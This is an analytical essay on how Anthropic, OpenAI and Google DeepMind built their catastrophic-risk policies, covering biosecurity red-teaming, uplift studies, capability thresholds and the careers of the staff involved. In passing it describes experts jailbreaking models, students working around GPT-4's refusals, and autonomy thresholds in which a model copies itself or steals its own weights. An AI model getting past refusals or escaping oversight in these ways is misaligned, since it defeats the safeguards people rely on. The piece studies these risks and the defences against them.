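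The company learned very little about weapons or hacking from the study. The models were trained partly on Python code, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that exploited this. They thought that experts might have tried some, and that their own instructions, kept vague to encourage creativity, had given workers no hint that such requests could succeed. When workers asked for help with a bomb or an illegal drug, the researchers did not know whether those workers knew enough chemistry to tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one. As one remedy, the researchers proposed bringing in outside organisations that specialised in the field.

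Six of the seven founders co-wrote the paper. Several of them had mainly trained the models or kept them running, but Clark helped design and run the experiments and worked on the policy proposals. The founders therefore had a say in the study, which was mostly about offensive text. This is some evidence against the idea that they arrived with a biosecurity agenda ready to write down. It is not strong evidence, since anonymous crowdworkers are the wrong people to test a model's knowledge of virology, but the study is the fullest evidence of what the company was checking for in 2022.

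### The biology project

In February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's public release, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific began testing language models for their developers. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told a Senate forum that Anthropic had approached his firm.

Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions about the gaps in knowledge that would hold an attacker back. They asked the models each question at least ten times, because a language model's answers can vary. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time, and a few important ones nearly always. A team member with postdoctoral experience in the relevant kind of laboratory judged the models' advice on fixing failed procedures to be at postdoctoral level.

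With the developers' help, Casagrande's team tested versions of the models that simulated how well they had performed several months or a year earlier, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. The older versions did significantly worse. He concluded that a study a year earlier would probably have found the risk low, and that a study a year later might have come too late. If he is right, Anthropic started looking at about the time there was first something to find. This fits the explanation that the rules came about because models improved, though someone still had to decide to look for the risk.

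Anthropic published its own account, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), on 26 July. It said biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours over six months testing its model through a secure interface, without the monitoring that applied to ordinary customers. They learned to jailbreak the model, which means phrasing requests so that it gives answers it would normally refuse. Anthropic reported that the model could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, though in most areas not often, and that larger models were more capable. It thought that a model without safeguards could help someone misuse biology faster than internet access alone would, and could let them do things they otherwise could not. It called both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and thought they could become serious within two to three years.

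The project also led to training changes that helped the model tell harmful uses of biology from harmless ones. It led the company to add classifiers, smaller programs that scan text and flag or block dangerous material, to make it harder to collect the many linked pieces of expert information an attack would need. Both changes were in the public version of the model by the time Anthropic described the work.

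Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Anthropic reasonably withheld the details as too sensitive, so the evidence comes from a company that sells models and a firm that sells tests of them. The project also didn't measure uplift, though Anthropic listed a comparison between a model and a search engine as an important future experiment. The RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, made an early attempt to measure uplift, working with Gryphon. Teams planned an attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better on the operational side of the plan but no better on the science. Casagrande called the result preliminary because there were few teams, and said nobody had yet run a large enough comparison.

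Anthropic hired Gryphon again to decide what its models should refuse to help with. At workshops, more than 20 biosecurity experts named dangers well beyond weapons aimed at people, including damage to ecosystems and interference with laboratories. Casagrande didn't want AI companies to view the subject too narrowly. The content of this part of the work came from biosecurity professionals, and it would be hard to credit it to anyone's reading of *The Precipice*.

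### Amodei's warning to the Senate

The day before Anthropic published its account, its chief executive testified before a Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) grouped the dangers of AI by when he expected them. He described bias, privacy and misinformation as present problems. He thought that within two to three years, AI could be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology". He placed a threat to humanity as a whole, from systems that act on their own, further in the future.

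He spent most of his time on the danger two to three years away. He said some steps in using biology to cause harm need expertise that nobody can get from Google or a textbook. The models of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, "but incompletely and unreliably", and he saw a substantial risk that their successors would fill in all of them unless developers took precautions. He named cyberattacks among his concerns but described no research on them, saying only that Anthropic suspected similar misuse might be possible in the cyber, chemical and nuclear domains.

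Amodei had signed a public statement that the risk of extinction from AI deserved attention, and he told the senators in his testimony that such risks were "at least potentially real". But he thought they were too abstract and distant to make policy about. He said it might be best to approach them indirectly, through more imminent risks "that serve as practice for them". Anthropic similarly wrote that it expected the methods from its biology project to help later with problems such as deception by AI systems, and to teach it about alignment.

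The founders' earlier writings had not made this connection. Someone who mainly fears a machine with the wrong goals can have reason to test a chatbot's knowledge of biology, because both problems require a company to predict a dangerous ability, measure it, and prepare safeguards in advance. Amodei may have adjusted his emphasis for senators, who were more likely to act on bioterrorism than on runaway machines. But he volunteered the connection in writing, when it would have been easier to leave out extinction.

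Amodei's testimony can also be read more cynically. He asked Congress to require all new models to pass rigorous tests before release, with priority given to national security risks. A company that had just built such tests could comply more easily than a rival that had not, or a group that gave its model away. But he also told the committee that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome", which would be a strange thing for the head of an AI company to say if he only wanted an advantage.

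Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had mentioned similar concerns to the Senate on 8 March, and Amodei cited him. Anthropic appointed Matheny as one of the first members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust that September. Amodei added his own company's test results. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* reported that senators of both parties largely left the other risks aside and concentrated on biology. At least some of the political demand for rules about AI and biology thus came after Anthropic's testimony and partly because of it.

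### The first policy

Eight weeks later, on 19 September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's RSP took effect. It defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it (Anthropic, 2023). The policy uses the language of existential risk in only one place, where Anthropic promised to keep a usage policy forbidding, among other things, content that could endanger "the continued existence of humankind".

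Anthropic based its rules on AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covered harmless systems, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, including Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

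The biology project clearly influenced this text. Anthropic's example of an ASL-2 model can provide bioweapons-related information that a search engine could not, but too unreliably to be useful. Amodei had told the Senate almost exactly the same thing about the models of the day. Bioweapons were also the company's "first area of effort" in designing tests for ASL-3, with other weapons and cyberattacks to follow.

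Anthropic committed to stop training if a test showed that a model was close to ASL-3 before the matching security was ready. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts both computing power and better training methods, and to set its warning thresholds early enough to leave a margin of about sixfold. It would also manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The company would compare its models with search engines and textbooks but not with rivals' chatbots, so that it could not call a dangerous model safe because competitors sold equally dangerous ones. The rules allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state racing toward catastrophe, which the company said it would use only after consulting governments.

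No individual signed the policy. In it, Anthropic wrote that it had designed the commitments in the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the nonprofit now called METR, were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. Its announcement of the policy credited the nonprofit with originating the wider framework and thanked it particularly for help with tests of autonomous abilities. Christiano joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust that month. People who had worried about uncontrolled AI for years came up with the idea of tying safeguards to thresholds, and biosecurity specialists supplied most of the biology that Anthropic put into it.

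Anthropic also acknowledged policy proposals then emerging in Britain, the European Union and the United States, and noted that its ASL-2 measures overlapped substantially with the voluntary commitments that it and other companies had made at the White House in July. The pause commitment is harder to trace to government, because the White House commitments, as Amodei described them, committed companies to testing their models but did not require the models to pass.

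### From threshold to safeguards: Claude Opus 4

The 2023 policy's general test for misuse was whether a model substantially increased the risk of catastrophe, which left a great deal to judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, replaced this test with more specific thresholds. A model would cross the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy them. It would cross another if it could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

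Anthropic first does a quick check of whether a model is notably more capable than the last one it examined in depth. A fourfold increase in effective compute counts, and so do six months of accumulated improvements in how people use and adapt the model. If the model qualifies, staff assess it comprehensively. They identify the most likely ways someone could misuse it and test for each. They must test versions without safety training, since a thief could remove that training, and try as hard as a realistic attacker would to get dangerous help. They also forecast how much better the model might perform before the next round of testing.

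The results go into a report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose job is to see that the company follows the policy. These two decide whether the model is safely below the thresholds, then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic can't show that the model is safely below a threshold, it must treat the model as though it had crossed that threshold, even without proof that the model is dangerous.

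Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, when version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in force. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific training develop CBRN weapons. Anthropic described the decision as precautionary.

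The doubt rested on several kinds of evidence. Within a year, Claude had gone from doing worse than leading experts to comfortably beating them on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, designed by the nonprofit SecureBio, even though the experts answered questions only in their own specialities. Anthropic had also run a controlled comparison of the kind missing in 2023. Volunteers had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the volunteers with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors.

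Anthropic conceded that a written plan is still some way from a weapon. In 2024 it had run a small laboratory trial in which eight people carried out basic procedures, some with Claude's help. The model made no measurable difference. The people without it did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many experts suppose. The trial was too small and basic to settle that question, and the company helped sponsor a larger study. In May 2025, then, Anthropic had good evidence that its model improved plans but none that it improved laboratory work. Under the burden of proof in its policy, the evidence about plans was enough to act on.

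A model in this position must meet two standards. Under the deployment standard, Anthropic must make it very hard for anyone to persistently get dangerous help from the model. For Opus 4, it used classifiers that check users' messages and the model's replies in real time and block a narrow range of material. The policy also requires Anthropic to test whether people can get past these defences, fix any weaknesses quickly, and keep monitoring. Under the security standard, Anthropic must protect the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes the model work, from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most of its own employees. This protection does not have to withstand a foreign intelligence service that specifically targets the company. Anthropic expected the security work to occupy 5 to 10% of its staff.

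Finally, the company runs another round of tests to check that the model does not also need ASL-4 safeguards. If the company cannot meet the ASL-3 standards immediately, it may use temporary measures that give the same protection, such as switching users to a weaker model for certain topics. If it cannot do that either, the policy requires it to withdraw the model, or to delete the weights if the problem is security.

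Amodei had told the Senate in July 2023 to expect serious danger in two to three years. Anthropic released Opus 4 after 22 months, so it had to act slightly sooner than his forecast implied. But Anthropic both made the forecast and ran the tests that appeared to confirm it. By September 2025, it had applied the classifiers only to models in the Opus 4 family.

In 2026 Anthropic used two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. CB-1 covers help with known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic treated only CB-1 as reached. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still judged that the model had not reached CB-2. The company's question had shifted since 2025 from whether a model might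 help a science graduate to how much it helped people who already had money and expertise.

### Cyber risk without a threshold

Anthropic's founders wrote about cyberattacks before they wrote about biological risk, since Clark and Amodei contributed to the 2018 report on malicious use. Anthropic's rules, however, gave cyber risk less priority than biological risk. The 2023 policy included cyber risk in its general misuse test, which required experts to try to misuse an ASL-3 model for cyberattacks before release. Anthropic had not yet worked out what level of hacking ability would be dangerous.

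Hacking also entered the 2023 policy through Anthropic's tests of whether a model could survive on its own. The company listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert between two and eight hours. Four of them involved skills useful to criminals, such as stealing credentials or exploiting a weakness in a website. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and passing half of the tasks would trigger ASL-3. Anthropic designed the tests, with advice from ARC Evals, to detect a model that might escape human control, so this part of the policy covered hacking because of fear of AI itself rather than of criminals.

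In October 2024 Anthropic removed cyber from its misuse thresholds and placed "cyber operations", meaning the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, on a list of abilities that needed further investigation. It said it would consult experts, run tests and publish updates, but it set no level at which safeguards would become compulsory. It reasoned that the same abilities might help defenders, so stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, while it saw no clear reason to expect a similar improvement in defence against CBRN weapons. The argument is reasonable, since a program that finds flaws in software can help the owner repair them, and nothing comparable protects people quickly from a new disease. It also suits Anthropic commercially, because its customers include many programmers, who would notice restrictions on code much sooner than restrictions on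 virology.

Anthropic revised the policy twice in 2025. Neither version 2.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective 31 March, nor the version in force for Opus 4 set a separate threshold for cyber. By the next full rewrite, in February 2026, the rules had given biology a defined place for more than two years without doing the same for cyber.

In 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos models because of what they could do in cyber operations. This was its most visible use of tiered access, which it had first described for biology. In 2023, it suggested giving a small group of vetted researchers access to a model with potentially harmful biological abilities, for work such as cancer research, while withholding it from everyone else. Its 2024 policy said that it might use tiered access or phased releases for models with advanced cyber abilities.

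Restricting access is a better response to the argument about defenders than a single threshold, because a company can let people who protect important systems use a model before attackers can. But this approach depends much more on the company's discretion. In 2024 Anthropic had promised in advance what it would do if a model crossed the CBRN threshold, while for cyber it had only a list of things it might consider.

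### Which steps came before outside demand?

Dates are the best guide to whether Anthropic was responding to pressure from governments or acting ahead of it.

| Step | Date | What outsiders had already done |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker study | 2022 | Researchers had published lists of harms from language models |
| Work with Gryphon begins | February 2023 | OpenAI had released ChatGPT about three months earlier |
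| Amodei's Senate testimony | 25 July 2023 | Matheny had warned the Senate in March, and companies had made the White House commitments four days earlier |
| First RSP | 19 September 2023 | Governments in Britain, the EU and the US had begun to propose policies |
| CBRN threshold in its 2024 form | 15 October 2024 | Companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul |
| ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | No new demand; the company's own policy set the trigger |

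The timing of the biology project supports the claim that founders and researchers brought these priorities into Anthropic better than the timing of any other step. Anthropic began the project about a month before Matheny's testimony and five months before the White House commitments, which covered biosecurity and cybersecurity testing and which the company says it had pushed for. It therefore paid for months of specialist work before any official had asked for it. It could have done so to get ahead of regulation, which was not hard to foresee after ChatGPT. But the project also produced uncomfortable findings about Anthropic's own product, which the company then took to officials.

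The written policy is weaker evidence, because by September 2023 there had already been a test result, a hearing and a set of public promises, all within two months. Under the timing check as stated, this counts against the claim. But Anthropic had commissioned the test, supplied the hearing's most alarming evidence and lobbied for the promises, so some of the outside demand that preceded the rule was partly its own work.

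The record does not show why Anthropic turned to biology in early 2023. It contains no statement about pathogens by a founder from before the project began, and Amodei's testimony came eight weeks before the policy but after his company had seen the results. Ganguli and colleagues had already given a reason to hire specialists, that crowdworkers could not judge technical answers. But this does not explain why the company chose virologists before, say, computer security consultants, who would have been easier to find and whose subject two of the founders had already written about.

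The evidence is stronger on who had authority over the rules. Amodei was chief executive when the company adopted the policy, the board had to approve any changes, and from 2024 the chief executive was one of two people who decided whether a model had come too close to a threshold. A founder could have blocked the biology rules at any stage. It is much less clear who drafted them. Setting a threshold for help with a weapon requires knowing in detail what a model can do and what an attacker lacks, and in 2023 the people who knew most about this were the specialists and the employees who had spent those 150 hours with them.

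## Who staffed the teams that test models for catastrophic risk?

By 2024, three companies employed people to find out what the newest models could do if misused. They worked on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, OpenAI's Preparedness team and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Team. The Google DeepMind team also coordinated work on the company's safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. Many of the leaders should have come from organisations that study extinction if the companies chose these people for their beliefs, and more should have come from machine learning, biology, computer security or government if they chose them for their skills.

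### Ten careers

| Person | Role | Earlier career | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logan Graham | Head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team | Adviser to the British prime minister; Oxford doctorate in machine learning | Government |
| Aleksander Madry | First head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, 2023–24 | Professor at MIT, where he directed the Center for Deployable Machine Learning | Academic machine learning |
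| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Head of Preparedness, 2024–25 | Manager in technology companies since 2009, including responsible AI at Facebook | None of the four |
| Tejal Patwardhan | Ran Preparedness day to day from July 2024 | Harvard graduate of 2020 | None of the four |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Head of Preparedness, 2026 | Technical staff at Anthropic; product manager at Google DeepMind | None of the four |
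| Allan Dafoe | Leader of DeepMind's framework | Director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | Existential-risk organisation |
| Anca Dragan | Leader of DeepMind's framework | Professor at Berkeley who studied how robots and people interact | Academic machine learning |
| Helen King | Leader of DeepMind's framework | Manager at DeepMind | None of the four |
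| Four Flynn | Leader of DeepMind's framework | Chief information security officer at Uber | Security |
| Rohin Shah | Co-developer of DeepMind's 2025 framework | Doctorate at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI | Academic machine learning, close to existential risk |

Only Dafoe clearly fits the existential-risk category. Shah is a borderline case because the Berkeley centre is a university computer science group, but its purpose is to study how people can keep control of very capable AI. None of the ten came from the biology profession, although these companies tested most carefully for biological risks. Four had backgrounds outside all the categories, mostly in technology companies.

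OpenAI picked Madry, an academic. DeepMind drew partly on the existential-risk field, and the one Anthropic leader in the table came from government.

Graham advised the British prime minister from July 2020 to July 2022, mainly on AI, research funding and technology security, according to the CV he gave a committee of the US House of Representatives (Graham, 2025). He says he wrote Britain's national AI strategy and oversaw its biosecurity and defence AI strategies. Earlier, he was the first hire on a project at X, Google's research lab, that applied machine learning to genetic data. He lists his job at Anthropic as starting in November 2022, about three months before Gryphon Scientific began its work on biology.

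That sequence may help explain why Anthropic looked at pathogens before computer security in early 2023, which is otherwise unclear. The company had just hired Graham, who had handled biosecurity for a government and had worked with biological data. His CV doesn't show that he chose the subject, and people often list their latest title for their whole time at an employer. But if he did influence the choice, Anthropic's work on biology came partly from someone who had worked at Downing Street. Graham also had some contact with the existential-risk circle. In 2020 he co-wrote a paper on how AI developers could let outsiders verify their claims, with many others including Miles Brundage, who had led the 2018 report on malicious use.

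Graham, the leader of Anthropic's red team, says he built a team of 15 researchers, and his career alone can't show what backgrounds the others had. Anthropic also didn't need him to introduce concern about catastrophic risk, because the people he worked for were already worried about it.

DeepMind had more staff whose careers had focused on extreme risk. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented the first version of the company's policy that May in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025), on the revision the following February, credits five developers, nine leaders and 33 other contributors. The leaders included the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and the other contributors included Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

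Dafoe's position matters more than a count of 47 names. He led the framework through its first two versions, so someone from an existential-risk organisation had authority over the text. That is much stronger evidence of influence than a staff member's attendance at a conference, though it doesn't show what the policy would have contained without him. King, by contrast, was DeepMind's senior director of responsibility, according to Semafor, and Flynn had a conventional career in corporate security. The company seems to have wanted people with these different backgrounds to agree on one document.

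DeepMind addressed risks that a security official would recognise before the one closest to the existential-risk tradition. Dragan and colleagues covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research in 2024, and concentrated on people who might misuse a model. The 2025 version was the first to set out an approach to deceptive alignment, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Shah, whose academic work had been about keeping AI under control, was one of its five developers.

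### What OpenAI set Preparedness up to do

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023, about a month after Anthropic published its first RSP. It presented the team as part of its contribution to a British government summit on AI safety and mentioned the voluntary commitments it had made at the White House in July, so outside demand clearly affected the timing. The team was to work out how dangerous frontier models are when deliberately misused, how a company can monitor, predict and protect against their dangerous abilities, and what a thief could do with a stolen model.

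OpenAI asked the team to track four categories of catastrophic risk: individualised persuasion, cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and autonomous replication and adaptation (a model's ability to copy itself, obtain money or computing power, and adjust to changing conditions). It also asked the team to write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", which became the Preparedness Framework.

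Madry had worked at MIT on the robustness of machine learning. A change to a photograph too small for a person to see can make a program mistake one object for another. Researchers in that field look for the worst input an opponent could choose and train the program to withstand it. A team that must imagine the worst use of a chatbot needs to think in a similar way, which would be a good enough reason to hire him even if he did not fear extinction.

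Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI's Head of Preparedness, told a Senate forum on 6 December 2023 that he wanted to move the discussion of catastrophic risk beyond hypothetical scenarios to measurements and predictions based on data (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*). Three days later, he told safety researchers that his subject was "not only existential risks" and included anything "merely catastrophic" (*Preparedness @ OpenAI*, 2023). He said elaborate stories about how things could go wrong were extremely useful for widening the search for risks, but the team had to be able to say whether a risk was real, and needed especially good evidence before saying that it wasn't real yet. He also admitted that the field did not have much science.

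In the same talk Madry explained how the new team, Preparedness, differed from two others at OpenAI. Safety Systems tried to stop people from exploiting the company's products. Superalignment worried about AI systems that might themselves do harm. Preparedness was to study what malicious people could do with AI, how that would change as models improved, and what the company should do about it. Its work overlapped with that of Safety Systems, and differed mostly in having to look further ahead. The possibility of a machine with its own goals, which had motivated much of the existential-risk movement, was largely Superalignment's concern.

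In December, OpenAI (2023) published the scoring system, which graded a model as low, medium, high or critical in each category. A low score meant roughly that the model added little to what people could already do. OpenAI called its definitions speculative. It also renamed the last category "model autonomy" and broadened it to include AI research by AI.

| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
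| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled attackers much faster, for example twice as fast, at key tasks | Finds and exploits valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help | Does this across all software, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| CBRN | Gives experts meaningfully better help with a known threat | Lets someone with basic training create a threat, or helps an expert develop a new one | Lets anyone create a known threat, or helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one |
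| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Matches someone who can change opinion across a whole country | Convinces almost anyone to act against their own interests |
| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and obtains resources | Does open-ended research work that would be a big step toward improving itself | Survives and copies itself with little instruction, steals its own weights, or does AI research alone |

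OpenAI scored each model before and after adding safeguards. A model that scored high or critical before safeguards needed stronger security against theft. After safeguards, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower in every category, and could keep developing it only if it scored high or lower. For example, if a model scored high on CBRN before safeguards, OpenAI could release it only if filters or other safeguards brought that score down to medium or lower.

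A single category was enough to trigger these rules. Staff had to test versions of the model adapted for the particular misuse, to find the worst known case, and repeat the tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a fourfold increase before retesting. OpenAI's Preparedness team reported to a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company, which advised the leadership. At the December talk, an audience member objected that a group of OpenAI employees was a biased sample. Madry replied that he disliked groupthink too, and that the company would take outside advice.

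This counts against a strong version of the claim that safety-focused founders and researchers carried catastrophic-risk priorities into AI companies. Two of Anthropic's founders had helped write about AI and cyberattacks in 2018, yet Anthropic still had no cyber threshold in its rules two years after its first policy. At OpenAI, an academic without that history led the team that produced one within two months. He wasn't working in isolation, though. OpenAI acknowledged other organisations' Responsible Scaling Policies in its framework. Under the autonomy category, it also warned that a model able to do AI research alone could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which machines build better machines faster and faster. That idea had been central to worries about superintelligence for decades. An existential-risk concern could evidently reach the policy without anyone from an existential-risk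 organisation running the team.

### Why persuasion came and went

Persuasion seems the category least likely to have come from the existential-risk movement. Neither Open Philanthropy's 2015 ranking nor Ord's *The Precipice* put it alongside engineered disease and AI. OpenAI had its own reasons to think about persuasion, because chatbots that converse with each user had made the old worry that GPT-2 could produce fake news more plausible. Brundage and colleagues had also treated political manipulation as one of the three areas of malicious use.

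When OpenAI launched the team, it also offered $25,000 in credits for its models to each of up to ten people who proposed the most original plausible misuses. Hundreds of people entered, and about 70% of them stressed that OpenAI's models might make malicious people more persuasive, through online radicalisation, polarisation or political influence. The winning ideas that OpenAI published included a financial crisis, blackmail, interference with aircraft radio and altered doses of medicine. None involved a pathogen, but this is weak evidence about what outsiders feared most, because the judges rewarded unusual ideas and pathogens were already on the team's list of risks. Persuasion was on that list too, which makes the entrants' interest in it striking.

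In April 2025 OpenAI published a second version of the framework and removed persuasion from the tracked categories. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its published rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also required the harm from a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Persuasion fits those conditions badly, because the damage from a million slightly misleading conversations builds up slowly and no test before release can establish whether a model would move a whole country's opinion.

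A less charitable explanation is that OpenAI dropped the persuasion category for commercial reasons, since a high score would have blocked a release under the 2023 rules and persuasive writing is part of what the company sells to marketers and salespeople. Either explanation makes more sense than the idea that people from the existential-risk movement pushed the category out to make room for their own concerns. Madry had left the team nine months earlier. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that Candela, a career manager, had been closely involved in preparing the new version, and that Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, was effectively leading the governance work.

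DeepMind went in the opposite direction five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. DeepMind's framework had more people from the existential-risk field behind it than the other company's did, so staff backgrounds predict very poorly how companies handle this category.

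### The 2024 biology study

OpenAI's Preparedness team published its first large experiment on 31 January 2024. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a test of whether GPT-4, the company's best model at the time, gave people better information about biological threats than the internet alone did.

The researchers recruited 100 people. Half were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. In each half, the researchers randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and their own knowledge, and let the other 25 use GPT-4 as well. The biologists who used GPT-4 got a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students got the ordinary version, which sometimes refused.

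All participants attempted five tasks, one for each stage of a biological attack, from idea to execution. Each task concerned a different organism, so nobody could combine the answers into one working plan. Graders who did not know which participants had used the model scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. The researchers also recorded how long people took and how hard they found the tasks.

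| Average gain from GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

People with GPT-4 did not work faster, find the tasks easier or come up with more original methods. Their gains in accuracy and completeness were not statistically significant and could plausibly be due to chance. OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift".

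That result offers limited reassurance, because with 25 people in each group the study could detect only very large effects. The researchers had also set a stricter threshold for significance because they were making many comparisons, and they noted that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if they had tested only that measure. They pointed out that the usual statistical caution guards against false alarms, while a company testing for danger should worry more about missing a real danger. The students' small gain is also hard to interpret, because they spent part of their time trying to get around GPT-4's refusals and were older and better educated than the researchers had wanted, with a median age of 25.

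The trial also gave some support to people who doubt that information is the main obstacle. The researchers found dangerous biological information easier to obtain online than they had expected, and concluded that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold attackers back. They did not test whether anyone could carry out the physical work.

This result is out of date because it applies to a model from 2023. In April 2025, Obsolete reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each found their most advanced models close to being able to give non-experts meaningful help with biological weapons. Two months earlier, a controlled trial had suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help terrorists make such weapons, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, which was retelling a TIME investigation. Members of Graham's team studied the results, and Anthropic delayed the release by ten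 days. In Anthropic's own trial in spring 2025, volunteers made clear gains with Claude Opus 4, which superseded OpenAI's finding, at least for written plans.

### Five months, nine months

Madry led Preparedness for about nine months. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning that still included related safety work, according to Fortune (2025). One former senior employee told Obsolete that for a time Madry had been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI with any real power. Candela took over the team, and Patwardhan, the first author of the biology study, ran it day to day. Candela stepped down in spring 2025 and described himself as an "intern" on a team that applied AI to healthcare. OpenAI then spread the work across several teams and put decisions about it under the Safety Advisory Group, which Agarwal chaired.

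In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at a salary of up to $555,000. On 3 February 2026 Sam Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic, had the job (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). Altman called him the best candidate he had met anywhere for the role.

Scandinaro joined OpenAI from an AI safety team at Anthropic, where he had spent only nine months. Mint's *'Things to move fast': Sam Altman hires ex- Anthropic engineer* cites his LinkedIn profile, which lists more than two and a half years as a product manager at Google DeepMind, where he worked on artificial training data for its Gemini models. He had also worked for the software companies Palantir and Unity and for Everyday Robots. On taking the OpenAI job, he wrote of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm", which is close to the language of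 existential risk. His record suggests that he was an experienced builder of AI products who took the danger seriously, rather than someone who carried a belief from one company to another, though he may well have brought some of Anthropic's methods with him.

He ran Preparedness for about five months. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that by August 2026 he had moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. By then OpenAI was disputing a claim that it had disbanded the team. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Jain had already led safety teams at OpenAI. She became interim head of safety systems that July, when the company put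 its safety staff under a research executive, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

### What the companies hired and what they bought

The companies bought much of their specialist knowledge from outside. Gryphon, the consultancy that had tested Anthropic's models, also wrote the five tasks for OpenAI's biology study, designed the marking scheme, trained the participants and supplied a virologist to grade the answers. Its head, Rocco Casagrande, is one of the study's 13 named authors. At Anthropic, Graham's team of 15 worked with dozens of outside contractors. Anthropic names Pattern Labs as its partner for cybersecurity tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

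The division of labour was sensible, because a company needs people who understand its models every day but needs a virologist who has studied weapons only when it designs or marks a test. It explains why so few biologists appear among the leaders. It also means that the early agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic that biology should be taken seriously is less independent than it might seem, because the same small firm helped produce the findings at both companies.

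Expertise generally explains the hiring better than belief does. OpenAI chose a specialist in worst-case behaviour, a manager, a recent graduate who ran experiments and a product manager from a rival. Anthropic chose a machine learning researcher who had advised a government on security. DeepMind is the exception, because Dafoe gained his expertise at an organisation built around extreme risk, and nobody can separate what he knew from what he believed. A person's career shows what an employer could see when hiring them, but not necessarily what they thought about extinction.

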